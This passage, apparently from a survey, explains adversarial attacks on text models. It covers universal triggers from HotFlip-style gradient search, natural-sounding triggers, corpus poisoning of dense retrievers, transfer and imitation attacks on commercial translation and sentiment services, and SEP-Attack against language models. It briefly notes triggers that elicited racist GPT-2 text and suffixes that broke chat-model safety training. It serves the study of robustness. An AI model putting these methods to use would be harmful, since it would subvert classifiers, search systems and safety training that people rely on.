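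The attack chooses replacement words using HotFlip's estimate, but with gradients averaged over a batch of reviews. The same trigger precedes every review, and each review gives a different gradient at a given trigger word's position. The average of these gradients is also the gradient of the average loss, so the attack can estimate how a new trigger word would change the average loss across the batch.

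Suppose the batch has three reviews and there are two candidate replacements for the first "the". The table uses invented numbers to show how much each candidate would lower the loss for "negative".

| Replacement | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turnip | 3.0 | −1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| zoning | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The universal attack uses "zoning" because it works on all three reviews, although "turnip" would be more effective against the first review alone.

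Wallace and colleagues also test a shortlist of words for each position on the batch (for sentiment, the 20 with the best estimates). They repeat this on further batches until the trigger stops changing.

### One perturbation for many images

The idea comes from image classifiers. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single small perturbation v that changes a classifier's label for most images. Their method builds v one image at a time instead of averaging gradients. It skips images whose label v already changes. For each of the others, it finds the smallest addition to v that would take the image across the decision boundary, adds it, and projects v back to within the size limit.

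They tested six networks on 50,000 photographs not used to compute v. When v could change each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels, it changed the label of 78 to 94 percent of the photographs, depending on the network. In another test, which limited the total length of v, a universal perturbation changed 85 percent of one network's labels, while random noise of the same length changed 10 percent.

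To explain this, they computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many images. Most of these perturbations lay close to a small subspace of the possible directions. If they had pointed in unrelated directions, no single v could have done much better than noise. A random vector from one such 100-dimensional subspace changed the labels of 38 percent of images that had not been used to find the subspace.

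Averaging gradients also depends on the gradients from different inputs partly sharing a direction. If 100 reviews had gradients of length 1 in unrelated directions, their average would have a length of about 0.1. But if every gradient had a component of 0.5 in the same direction, that component would still be 0.5 in the average. A successful trigger is therefore evidence that the same words affect the model's output in much the same way across many texts.

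A universal image perturbation is so faint that it almost certainly leaves the correct label unchanged. A trigger is plainly visible text, so the attack is valid only if the added words don't affect the correct answer.

### Film reviews and entailment

Wallace and colleagues attacked an LSTM sentiment classifier trained on SST. They excluded a list of sentiment words, so that the attack couldn't simply put "amazing" in front of a negative review. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6 to 23.6 percent. Longer triggers reduced accuracy further, on positive reviews to 46 percent with one word and 13 percent with ten.

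On SNLI, a one-word trigger in front of the hypothesis was enough. The search for these words used two entailment models together, ESIM and Decomposable Attention. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, and the label that Decomposable Attention predicted most often with the word added.

| Right label | Added word | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Usual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
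| Entailment | none | 89.5 | 89.5 | entailment |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.0 | 0.2 | contradiction |
| Entailment | sad | 1.5 | 0.5 | neutral |
| Entailment | championship | 0.8 | 0.1 | neutral |
| Neutral | none | 84.6 | 79.7 | neutral |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.5 | 8.5 | contradiction |
| Neutral | sleeps | 4.6 | 14.8 | contradiction |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3 | 84.8 | contradiction |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3 | 70.9 | contradiction |

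Some of these predictions may be right. "Sad two men are sitting down" is ungrammatical, but a reader who can make sense of it will probably take it to mean that the men are sad. If nothing in the premise indicates their mood, "neutral" is correct. Likewise, a reader might take "nobody" as negating the hypothesis, so "contradiction" would be correct if the premise entailed the original hypothesis.

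The neutral examples are better evidence of an error. If a premise doesn't settle whether two men are friends, it usually doesn't settle the negated claim either, so the answer should stay "neutral". With "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, Decomposable Attention predicted "contradiction" for 92 percent of these examples.

### Triggers that reverse a claim

In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) examined the same problem in fact checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or does neither. They searched for single words to put in front of claims. Of the 18 best triggers, 8 were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody". Adding one of these can reverse a claim's meaning, so the model may be right to change its answer.

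They therefore added a second model, which scores how similar the claim is with and without the trigger. The search now adds two slopes for each candidate word, one for the fact checker's loss and one for the similarity model's. This left one negation among the 18 best triggers, and it made the attack much weaker. For triggers meant to turn "supports" into "refutes", the fact checker's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two kinds of error, changed as follows:

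- 0.938 with no trigger
- 0.060 with ordinary triggers
- 0.702 with triggers that also had to keep the similarity high

So much of the original drop probably came from claims whose correct label had changed. The remaining drop could still include some second-order examples in the constraint sense, because this search, like GBDA's, can exploit the similarity model's mistakes.

### What triggers showed about SNLI

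Wallace and colleagues also used triggers to study what a model had learned. A word that works on thousands of sentences points to a general pattern in the model's behavior, whereas an ordinary adversarial example might depend on an oddity of one sentence. They asked whether the pattern came from the data.

They measured how strongly each word in SNLI's hypotheses is tied to each label with pointwise mutual information:

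PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose a word appears in 1 percent of hypotheses, and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. If the word and the label were unrelated, about 0.33 percent of hypotheses would be contradictions containing the word. If the actual figure is 0.9 percent, the ratio of actual to expected is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1.

"Nobody" has the highest PMI with "contradiction" of any word in the dataset. All ten triggers the paper lists for "contradiction" are in the top 3 percent of words for that label, including "sleeping", "cats" and "aliens". A plausible reason is that crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses from photo captions, and an easy way to contradict a caption about a man playing football is to write that he is sleeping. A model can learn to predict "contradiction" from "sleeping" without comparing the hypothesis with the premise.

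The association is strong enough to use in an attack without gradients. When Wallace and colleagues added the words most strongly associated with the "contradiction" label, Decomposable Attention's accuracy on entailment examples fell to 2.3 percent with "no", 1.5 percent with "tv" and 3.8 percent with "naked". Adding "no" might reverse the meaning of the hypothesis, but "tv" lowered accuracy without doing so.

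Triggers for "entailment" fit the pattern less well. Only half of the ten listed are in the top 5 percent for that label, and the triggers rarely changed the prediction. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the hypothesis shares many words with the premise, and a fixed trigger can't create that overlap for every example. Another explanation, from logic, is that adding a word to a hypothesis usually makes it claim more, and a premise is less likely to entail a stronger claim.

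PMI shows which associations exist in the data, while a trigger shows which of them the model uses. Researchers are still working on this kind of diagnosis. *UNMASK* (2026), for example, tries to find shortcuts in text classifiers and verify that they cause the predictions.

### Planting an answer

In SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, a model answers a question by selecting a span of text from a given paragraph. The trigger contains the answer the attacker wants the model to select. For "where" questions, this answer was "new york", and the search chose the words around it, producing text like "where new york may area where they". An attack succeeded only if the model selected exactly the planted answer.

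The target was BiDAF, which the table calls correct only when its answer matches exactly. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Question word | Correct without a trigger | Attack success, planted answer alone | Attack success, full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 32.3 | 0.6 | 31.6 |
| Who | 72.5 | 13.8 | 48.3 |
| When | 80.6 | 28.6 | 44.0 |
| Where | 60.0 | 16.9 | 46.7 |

Wallace and colleagues don't report accuracy after the attack, but the success rate puts an upper limit on it. The planted answer is almost always wrong, so accuracy on "when" questions must have fallen from 80.6 percent to at most about 56 percent. Their abstract gives a higher success rate of 72 percent for "why" questions, but they measured it with a shortened trigger on a different model.

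Word associations explain these triggers less well than they explain the SNLI triggers. "Because" has the highest PMI of any word just before the answer to a "why" question, and the "why" trigger contains it. But when Wallace and colleagues surrounded "new york" with high-PMI words, the attack worked on only 19.9 percent of questions, barely more than with "new york" alone. Word order also matters. Shuffling the "why" trigger cut its average success from 31.6 to 1.7 percent.

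The models also seem to look for any answer of the right type. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in the finished trigger slightly raised its success, to 49.2 percent. When the researchers cut every question down to the single word "where?", BiDAF chose the planted answer every time. This shows that the trigger works when the model has only the question word to go on, though choosing the planted answer isn't an error here, because a bare "where?" has no right answer. Earlier research had found that SQuAD models often give the same answer whether or not they see the rest of the question.

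Wallace and colleagues also found a trigger that led GPT-2 to produce racist text. Researchers later used the same kind of search to attack the safety training of chat models.

### A filter for nonsense

The main objection to universal triggers is that people would notice a phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes" at the start of a review. A simple program could also catch it, because the words are rare. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, point out that the three words have an average frequency of 14 in SST, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews.

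A defender can also plant weaknesses in a classifier for the attacker's search to find, then watch for inputs that exploit them, as Le, Park and Lee (2020) do in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*. They report detecting up to 99 percent of trigger attacks while wrongly flagging less than 2 percent of ordinary texts in most cases. But where attacks are rare, most alarms could still be false. If 100 out of 100,000 reviews contained a trigger, a detector with rates of 99 and 2 percent would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 2,000 others.

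### Searching for natural phrases

Song and colleagues replied to the objection by looking for triggers that read like English. Instead of choosing words separately, they use a text generator that turns a list of random numbers, n, into a phrase. The numbers are continuous, so the attack can take small steps, as projected gradient descent does on images:

1. Generate a phrase from n and put it in front of a batch of texts.
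2. Compute how the classifier's loss changes with each number in n, using a method like Gumbel-softmax to get a gradient through the choice of words.
3. Move n in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If n is now more than a distance of 10 from its starting point, move it back to that limit.

The limit restricts n to values for which the generator produces readable text. The attack runs 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points, then picks a phrase by weighing the classifier's accuracy against how improbable the phrase is under GPT-2.

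The best three-word phrase for negative reviews was "combined energy efficiency", which reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 82.6 to 20.0 percent. The next table compares eight-word triggers by accuracy, in percent. The last column uses the most harmful of 256 random phrases from the same generator, chosen without gradients.

| Texts attacked | No trigger | Wallace and colleagues' method | Natural trigger | Best random phrase |
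|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, positive | 89.0 | 15.5 | 27.0 | 43.2 |
| SST, negative | 82.6 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 39.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 89.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 79.8 | 23.0 | 26.8 | 42.8 |

The natural triggers are a little weaker than the nonsense ones but still lower accuracy a lot. The gradient clearly helps on film reviews but adds nothing on SNLI's entailment examples, because a random phrase already brings accuracy there to zero.

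This is less surprising if we read the phrases as part of the hypothesis. One three-word trigger for entailment was "he was jailed". A premise about two men sitting side by side entails that they are sitting, but not that he was jailed and they are sitting, so a model is right to stop predicting entailment. More natural triggers make this problem worse, because readers are more likely to treat a fluent phrase as a claim. Song and colleagues asked people whether the text seemed natural, but not what its label should be.

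Shown one trigger of each kind, people judged the new one more natural 77.8 percent of the time and the older one 10.9 percent, and were unsure about the rest. When they rated whole texts, they judged 44.3 percent of those with a new trigger to be natural, compared with 22.8 percent for the older method and 83.1 percent for unaltered text. Most readers would still notice something wrong with the eight-word trigger for negative reviews, "Will deliver a deeply affected children from parents".

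*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gets more grammatical phrases by restricting Wallace and colleagues' search to patterns such as adverb, adjective, noun, and penalising phrases that GPT-2 finds improbable. Reported accuracy on positive SST reviews falls from 91 percent to as low as 4 percent. But the search allows sentiment words, and one of the triggers is "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A review that opens this way is at best mixed, so "negative" is a defensible answer. The gradient also hardly matters when such words are allowed. A random search found "pointless sooooo lifeless", which left accuracy at 11 percent, compared with 9 percent for Wallace and colleagues' original method.

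Their word counts suggest why "comedy comedy blutarsky" worked in the original experiments. After they removed very common words such as "film", "comedy" was among the three most frequent words in SST's positive reviews. It isn't a sentiment word, so a list of banned words misses it, but a classifier may have learned to treat it as one.

### One passage for many searches

The validity of a universal trigger is less doubtful when the attack targets a search engine. A dense retriever turns each query and each passage into a vector and returns the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the query's. An attacker can add a passage to the collection that is designed to rank highly for many unrelated queries. If the passage is gibberish, it answers none of them, so a high rank is always a mistake.

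Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, repeated an earlier attack of this kind. The attack chooses each word of a 50-token passage using the gradient averaged over a batch of queries. They added one such passage to a collection of 2.7 million. It appeared in the top 20 results for 80.1 percent of new queries with the Contriever retriever, but for 1 percent or less with three other retrievers.

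They also made the search much faster. The average of a passage's dot products with many queries equals its dot product with the average query:

(1/N) Σ qᵢ·p = ((1/N) Σ qᵢ)·p

The attack can therefore compute one gradient for the average query instead of one per query, which cut the time per passage from 4 hours to 15 minutes. The two versions' success rates differed somewhat, and Li and colleagues attribute the new version's greater variability to its use of a single gradient. That explanation is doubtful, because the single gradient equals the average of the separate gradients for the same batch of queries.

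Contriever may have done so badly because a dot product grows with the length of the passage's vector, as well as with how closely the vector points in the query's direction. In a related test on another collection, Contriever's vectors for the attack's passages had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. In Dragon+, a more robust retriever, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65. Ranking passages by angle alone would remove the advantage of longer vectors, although the attack might still find a direction that suits many queries.

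## Transfer between models and datasets

Running GBDA or searching for a trigger requires the target's gradients, which companies rarely release. An attacker without them can train a similar model, make adversarial examples against it and submit those to the target. This works if the examples transfer, meaning that a text altered to fool one model also fools another. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer between image classifiers. Examples transfer between text models too, but published success rates range from about 9 to more than 99 percent, largely because the experiments measure different things.

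### What a transfer rate measures

The source model is the one the attacker uses to make the examples. If 500 altered texts fool the source and 95 of them also fool the target, the transfer rate is 95/500, or 19 percent.

Most transfer experiments on text use a source model and a target model trained on the same data. A harder test uses a target trained on another dataset for the same task, such as full IMDB reviews instead of SST's short phrases. The hardest test would also change the task, for example by running a topic classifier on a film review altered to fool a sentiment classifier. None of the experiments described below changes the task.

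Turbal and colleagues studied how transfer learning affects robustness. They trained models on 12,000 texts about one kind of bias and then on 600 texts about another, and compared them with models trained on only the 600. For GPT-2 on gender bias, the extra training raised the attack success rate from 39.7 to 47.8 percent. (The paper's text reports this rise for hate speech, but its table lists it under gender bias.) Because they generated new attacks for each model, the experiment doesn't test whether an adversarial example made against one model fools another.

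A high transfer rate may only mean that the target is fragile. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, correct for this with a base rate. They train the target twice from different random starting values, make examples against one copy and measure how often they fool the other. In their illustration, the base rate is 90 percent for model A and 60 percent for model B. Examples made against model C fool A 70 percent of the time and B 50 percent. Relative to the base rates, they transfer better to B, since they fall 10 points short of B's base rate and 20 points short of A's.

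The correction is useful but rough. Dividing by the base rate can give a different ranking from subtracting it. If C's examples fooled A 75 percent of the time and B 48 percent, they would be 15 points below A's base rate and 12 points below B's, which puts them closer to B's. As a proportion, they would be closer to A's, at 83 percent of A's base rate and 80 percent of B's.

The baseline also doesn't remove texts whose correct label has changed. Every good classifier will label "a deep and meaningless film" negative, so that example would transfer perfectly even though no model is wrong. Second-order examples in the constraint sense can therefore make transfer look better than it is.

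### Sixty-three classifiers

Yuan and colleagues' 63 classifiers included CNNs, LSTMs and bidirectional LSTMs (BiLSTMs), which read a text in both directions. These models had one to six layers and took words, characters or both as input. The word-based ones started from random embeddings or from pre-trained GloVe, word2vec or fastText embeddings. The other three classifiers were BERT and the related models RoBERTa and ALBERT. All 63 were trained to classify either AG's News articles by topic or MR's film-review sentences by sentiment.

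The two attacks are PWWS, a greedy synonym attack, and Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack without its language model. Neither uses gradients, and both took synonyms with the right part of speech from WordNet. For each source model, Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts and tried 500 of the successful examples on the other models.

They changed one property of the models at a time to see which differences matter. The table shows how many percentage points the transfer rate fell below the target's base rate.

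| Difference between source and target | AG's News, PWWS | AG's News, genetic | MR, PWWS | MR, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embeddings | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The factors rank in the same order in all four columns, except where the smaller ones differ by about as much as rounding could explain. But the size of their effects can depend heavily on the attack. Changing the tokenisation lowers transfer by more than 28 points with PWWS, but by at most 5 with the genetic attack. An attacker using the genetic method might therefore not care much which source model they have.

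Tokenisation may matter because many WordNet synonyms are rare. Yuan and colleagues measured how much each replacement for "Storage" in one headline lowered the models' scores for the right label. In several word-based models, the drop was exactly the same for "entrepot", "storehouse" and three other words, as would be expected if none of the five were in the models' vocabularies and all were mapped to the same "unknown" token. For such a model, the swap amounts to deleting "Storage". A model that takes characters or pieces of words as input still receives the letters of "storehouse" and can respond differently.

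The next table gives transfer rates for PWWS on AG's News, without the baseline correction. Each figure is a percentage, averaged over all pairs of models from the two families.

| Source | Target: LSTM | Target: BiLSTM | Target: CNN | Target: BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| BiLSTM | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| CNN | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT family | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

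Examples transfer best within a model family, at rates of about 40 to 45 percent. Between families, LSTM examples fool BERT-family models 19.0 percent of the time, while BERT-family examples fool LSTMs 35.7 percent of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-family models rely on more words, so changing a few affects them less. Perhaps an attack also has to change more words to fool such a model, and the extra changes help fool other models too. Counting the changed words for each source model would test this.

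The low figures for the BERT family can't be attributed to architecture alone, because these models also split words into pieces and were trained on far more text. Yuan and colleagues conclude that pre-training helps against transferred examples even when only the embeddings are pre-trained. Their averages support this for GloVe, but barely for word2vec and fastText. Models with GloVe embeddings erred on 38.4 percent of transferred examples, compared with 41.3 percent for word2vec, 41.2 percent for fastText and 41.5 percent for random embeddings.

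Adversarial examples transferred from word-based to character-based models only about 22 percent of the time, and in the other direction 23 to 26 percent of the time. Among character-based models, the rate was 38.6 percent.

### Attacking several models at once

An example that fools one model may depend on a quirk of that model, but this is less likely if the attack targets several models at once. Yuan and colleagues average the models' scores for each label and attack the ensemble as if it were a single classifier.

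They choose the members with another genetic algorithm, which searches over sets of models instead of texts. To rate a set, it finds the best transfer rate that any member achieves against each target, using the less successful of the two attacks for each member-target pair. It then averages these best rates over all targets, so the score favours members that make up for each other's weaknesses. On the AG's News figures, a set of word-based models would get about 22 percent for a character-based target, and adding another character-based model would raise this to about 39 percent.

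Attacks on the chosen ensembles transferred better than attacks on single models, and usually better than attacks on ensembles picked by a senior researcher. Sometimes they beat the average base rate, meaning they worked better than attacks on a second copy of the target. Expanding an ensemble beyond six models brought little further improvement.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the algorithm works, because it chose the ensembles using transfer rates to the same models that later served as targets. An attacker who wants to fool an unknown model doesn't have those rates.

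### Replacement rules that need no queries

Yuan and colleagues then condensed the ensemble attack into a list of rules, each of which names a label, a word and its replacement. They go through the training texts, try every allowed synonym and record how the ensemble's scores change. The strength of a rule is the average of

(fall in the right label's score) + (total rise in the other labels' scores)

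Suppose replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" in a positive review lowers the score for "positive" from 2.0 to 1.2 and raises the score for "negative" from −1.0 to −0.5. The swap is then rated 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 for that review. To attack a new text, the attacker applies the strongest matching rules until 30 percent of the words have changed. The attacker needs the text's correct label but no access to the target model.

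They also made rules from the training data alone, using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how closely a word is associated with a label. These rules favour replacing a word common in the correct class with one common in another. The table compares the success rates of all four methods, in percent.

| Dataset and target | Ensemble rules | PMI rules | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
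| AG's News, all 63 models | 69.0 | 39.6 | 69.1 | 82.4 |
| AG's News, BERT | 33.0 | 19.7 | 33.2 | 65.5 |
| MR, all 63 models | 87.7 | 79.0 | 92.0 | 95.8 |
| MR, BERT | 58.3 | 45.1 | 78.5 | 92.8 |

The ensemble rules do about as well as PWWS on AG's News, although PWWS needs around 176 queries per text. But the rules keep changing words up to the limit, while a search attack can stop as soon as the prediction flips. The rules may therefore produce worse text for the same success rate.

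The abstract's claim to fool "almost all existing models" fits some examples better than the average results. Three news stories printed in the paper fool all 63 models. In one, "President Bush" becomes "Chairman Bush", and in another, "Nortel Networks" becomes "Nortel Web". However, the rules failed against BERT on two thirds of the AG's News texts.

Some rules for film reviews also change the sentiment. Replacing "average" with "mediocre" makes a review less favourable, and a "harrowing" film may be good, while an "excruciating" one rarely is. A classifier that responds to these swaps is detecting a real difference in meaning. Yuan and colleagues report no human check of the altered texts, so the share of real errors is unknown.

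They repeated the procedure for entailment on SNLI and tested the new rules on three models not used to find them. The rules succeeded on 72.4 percent of texts against ESIM, 73.8 percent against Decomposable Attention and 68.4 percent against XLNet, a pre-trained model related to BERT. TextFooler, which queried each target about 24 times per text, succeeded on 72.9, 75.8 and 67.7 percent. This is good evidence that the rules work on unseen models, but it doesn't show transfer between tasks, because the rules came from models trained on SNLI.

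### Triggers and examples found with gradients

Wallace and colleagues also tested their triggers on models they had not used in the search, and their 72 percent on SQuAD's "why" questions comes from such a test. Their search on SNLI used both models, so the near-zero accuracies there are not transfer results.

Song and colleagues tested whether their more natural triggers transfer between models and between datasets. The next table gives the drop in the target's accuracy.

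| Trigger found on | Tested on | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SST | BERT, SST | 13.91% | 51.19% |
| BERT, SST | LSTM, SST | 41.26% | 25.33% |
| LSTM, SST | LSTM, IMDB | 28.85% | 18.13% |
| LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SST | 33.67% | 30.05% |

The paper doesn't specify whether these drops are in percentage points or shares of the original accuracy, but the difference is small. BERT began at 91.15 percent on negative reviews, so a drop of 51.19 would leave it at about 40 percent if the figure is in percentage points and about 44 percent if it is a share.

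The LSTM's trigger for positive reviews barely affects BERT, but its trigger for negative reviews more than halves BERT's accuracy. The synonym-swap results showed BERT to be consistently harder to fool, but these results don't. Each figure depends on a single phrase, so a different trigger might change the pattern.

Only the IMDB tests here move an attack to another dataset for the same task. They show that a trigger can still harm a target model trained on different and much longer reviews. But adding any odd phrase might cause some of this harm. A fair comparison would add random phrases from the same text generator to the reviews given to the target, as Song and colleagues did for the source models but not for the transfer tests.

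GBDA's transfer results look much stronger because each text gets up to 1,000 attempts. The attacker optimises token probabilities on GPT-2, then draws texts from them and submits each to the target model until one succeeds. Over 1,000 draws, a 0.3 percent chance of success per draw gives a 95 percent chance of at least one success. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, this procedure reduced BERT's accuracy on AG's News from 95.1 to 8.8 percent, and also reduced RoBERTa's to 10.7 percent and ALBERT's to 7.5 percent.

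The query counts suggest that most successes came early. BERT withstood the attack on 8.8 percent of the news stories. If each of those stories used all 1,000 draws, they account for 88 of the average 107 queries per story, which leaves an average of about 20 draws for each success. The examples therefore transfer fairly well, but the accuracy figures don't show how often the first example drawn works.

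### Imitating a translation system

An attacker can improve transfer by training a source model to behave like the target. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* does this for the English–German services of Google, Bing and Systran. The attackers submit English sentences, collect the German translations and train their own model on the pairs. The paper estimates that the data for one such model could cost as little as $10.

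The attackers then run a HotFlip-style search on the imitation model and submit the results to the real service. In one attack, they try to turn a chosen word in the translation into its antonym. In another, they scramble an English sentence into nonsense that still produces the original translation, which is often malicious. The transfer rates include only examples that worked on the imitation model.

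| Service | Word turned into its antonym | Nonsense with the same translation |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 23.0% | 11.0% |

For Google, the antonym attack worked on 87.5 percent of sentences against the imitation model, and 22 percent of those successes transferred to the real service, or about 19 percent of all sentences (0.875 × 0.22). This rate is low compared with GBDA's, but each example gets only one attempt and has to produce a particular mistake. In one serious mistake, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help led Google to translate the new temperature as "22°C", a comfortable room temperature.

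Imitating the target model improves transfer. Adversarial examples made against an ordinary translation model trained on public data transferred to Google's translation system only 8.8 percent of the time, about half the rate for examples made against the imitation model.

Triggers also transferred to Systran and Bing. Adding "Siehe", German for "see", seven times to an English sentence reduced the BLEU score of Systran's translation, which measures word overlap with the original translation on a scale up to 100, to 5.46. Adding seven random tokens instead left scores of 62.2 and 58.8 in two trials, so the damage did not come just from adding text. Another phrase made Bing drop both the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 test sentences.

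Evidence conflicts on whether suffixes optimised against chat models transfer to other models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that suffixes found on open models also worked on several commercial ones. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that such suffixes did not transfer reliably between open models.

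### Transfer between image classifiers

Image attacks transfer unevenly too, even though an attacker can adjust every pixel. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred attacks under common settings. Most tests used 1,000 photographs and allowed each pixel to change by up to 16 of the 256 brightness levels.

The next table shows a few of their results, in percent. All the examples come from attacks on ResNet-50, a convolutional network like VGG-16 and Inception-v3. ViT and Swin are transformers, like BERT.

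| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| The same with 10 smaller steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| 10 steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| 10 steps with momentum and averaged gradients | 100.0 | 84.7 | 64.3 | 25.2 | 53.1 |

Taking ten small steps instead of one doubles the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowers it on every other model in the table, probably because the extra steps exploit details specific to ResNet-50. Momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step, makes the search less sensitive to such details, and averaging gradients from several nearby images helps further. Text attackers face the same trade-off, since the search that works best against their own model may not produce the examples that work best against other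 models.

Adversarial examples made on a convolutional network fool other convolutional networks more often than they fool transformers, much as Yuan and colleagues found that examples made on LSTMs fool other LSTMs more often than they fool BERT. The momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone had a success rate of 14.5 percent on ViT and 28.1 percent on Swin. Attacking four convolutional networks together raised these rates to 32.2 and 65.3 percent.

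Forcing a particular wrong label is much harder than causing any error. In the targeted tests, a plain ensemble attack succeeded on 99.7 percent of images against ResNet-50 and on none against ViT. This makes the translation attacks look more impressive, since they also sought particular mistakes. Targeted and untargeted attacks can't be compared on sentiment classifiers with two labels, because there is only one wrong label.

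The benchmark's success rates are hard to interpret without the model's error rate on unaltered images, because Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer on an altered image as a success, whatever the cause. On an adversarially trained model, the four attacks in the table succeeded 40.0, 39.7, 40.6 and 43.6 percent of the time. The attacks differ greatly in strength but have similar success rates here, so most of the successes are probably images that this model gets wrong without any attack.

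### SEP-Attack and large language models

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also try to avoid one model's quirks in *SEP-Attack*, a text attack that uses an ensemble of four classifiers but varies how much each one counts. To attack BERT, for example, they use RoBERTa, ALBERT, an LSTM and a CNN. The attack doesn't use gradients.

It first draws many random sets of weights for the four models and picks four sets that differ from one another. To measure how different they are, it arranges their dot products in a matrix and computes the determinant. With two models, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a determinant of 1, while (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give 0.01, so the method is far more likely to choose the first pair. (The printed formula also divides by the determinant for all the sets together, which is zero if there are more sets than models. This doesn't affect which choice has the larger determinant.)

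For each set of weights, the attack repeats a search ten times:

1. Rank the words by how much deleting each one lowers the ensemble's confidence.
2. Replace words with damaging synonyms until the text has changed by more than 20 percent.
3. Restore original words, starting with those whose restoration helps the ensemble least, until the change is within 15 percent.

The attack generates up to 40 altered texts. It then tries a few variants of each text with other synonyms, and ranks a text higher if its variants also fool the ensemble. It submits the ten highest-ranked texts to the target model and succeeds if any of them changes the prediction.

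The table gives success rates against BERT, in percent. The first method is TextFooler run against an ensemble, and the second uses Yuan and colleagues' replacement rules.

| Dataset | TextFooler on an ensemble | Replacement rules | SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 19.1 | 38.0 | 70.2 |
| AG's News | 12.7 | 22.4 | 58.8 |
| Yelp | 27.5 | 42.7 | 93.0 |
| IMDB | 37.4 | 25.9 | 99.1 |

These rates count an attack as successful if any of up to ten queries succeeds, so they can be higher than the transfer rate for single examples. If each of ten texts had an independent 10 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 65 percent of the time. All three methods were allowed ten queries, but the replacement rules normally produce one altered text per input, so they may have made little use of the other nine.

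Liu and colleagues also report beating attacks limited to 100 queries of the target model. That limit is low for TextFooler, which averaged 1,134 queries per IMDB review in its original tests. The comparison shows that transfer works better when queries are scarce, but it doesn't show that transfer works better in general.

Training BERT on HotFlip's adversarial examples lowered SEP-Attack's success rate from 58.8 to 33.3 percent on AG's News, but only from 99.1 to 85.4 percent on IMDB. SEP-Attack also transferred to commercial sentiment services. On 100 Yelp reviews, it had a success rate of 64.1 percent against Alibaba Cloud and 75.3 percent against Google Cloud.

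Liu and colleagues then used three language models as classifiers:

| Target | AG's News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |

Examples made against small classifiers can change the answers of much larger models. Wang, Liang and colleagues' one-query attack on GPT-4o, which also starts from a substitute classifier, is further evidence of this. But all of these language models are much weaker than the strongest ones of 2026, so the results may not apply to those.

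Another problem is that the altered texts may not keep the original meaning. One Yelp example replaces "great" with "whopping" in praise of a restaurant's soup, and an IMDB example turns "good" performances into "adequate" ones. "Adequate" is weaker praise, and a few such changes could make a favourable review lukewarm. When a language model changes its answer on two thirds of the reviews, it may often be classifying the altered versions correctly. Liu and colleagues report no human labels for the altered texts, so we can't tell how often.

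### Why examples transfer

One explanation for transfer is that different models learn the same accidental patterns from their data. If "network" happens to appear only in negative reviews, any model trained on those reviews may treat it as a sign of a negative review. Researchers have tested this explanation on text more directly than any other. Yuan and colleagues' PMI rules use only word counts and labels, yet they fooled the 63 models on 79.0 percent of MR texts and 39.6 percent of AG's News texts. Wallace and colleagues also found that words tied to "contradiction" in SNLI make effective triggers.

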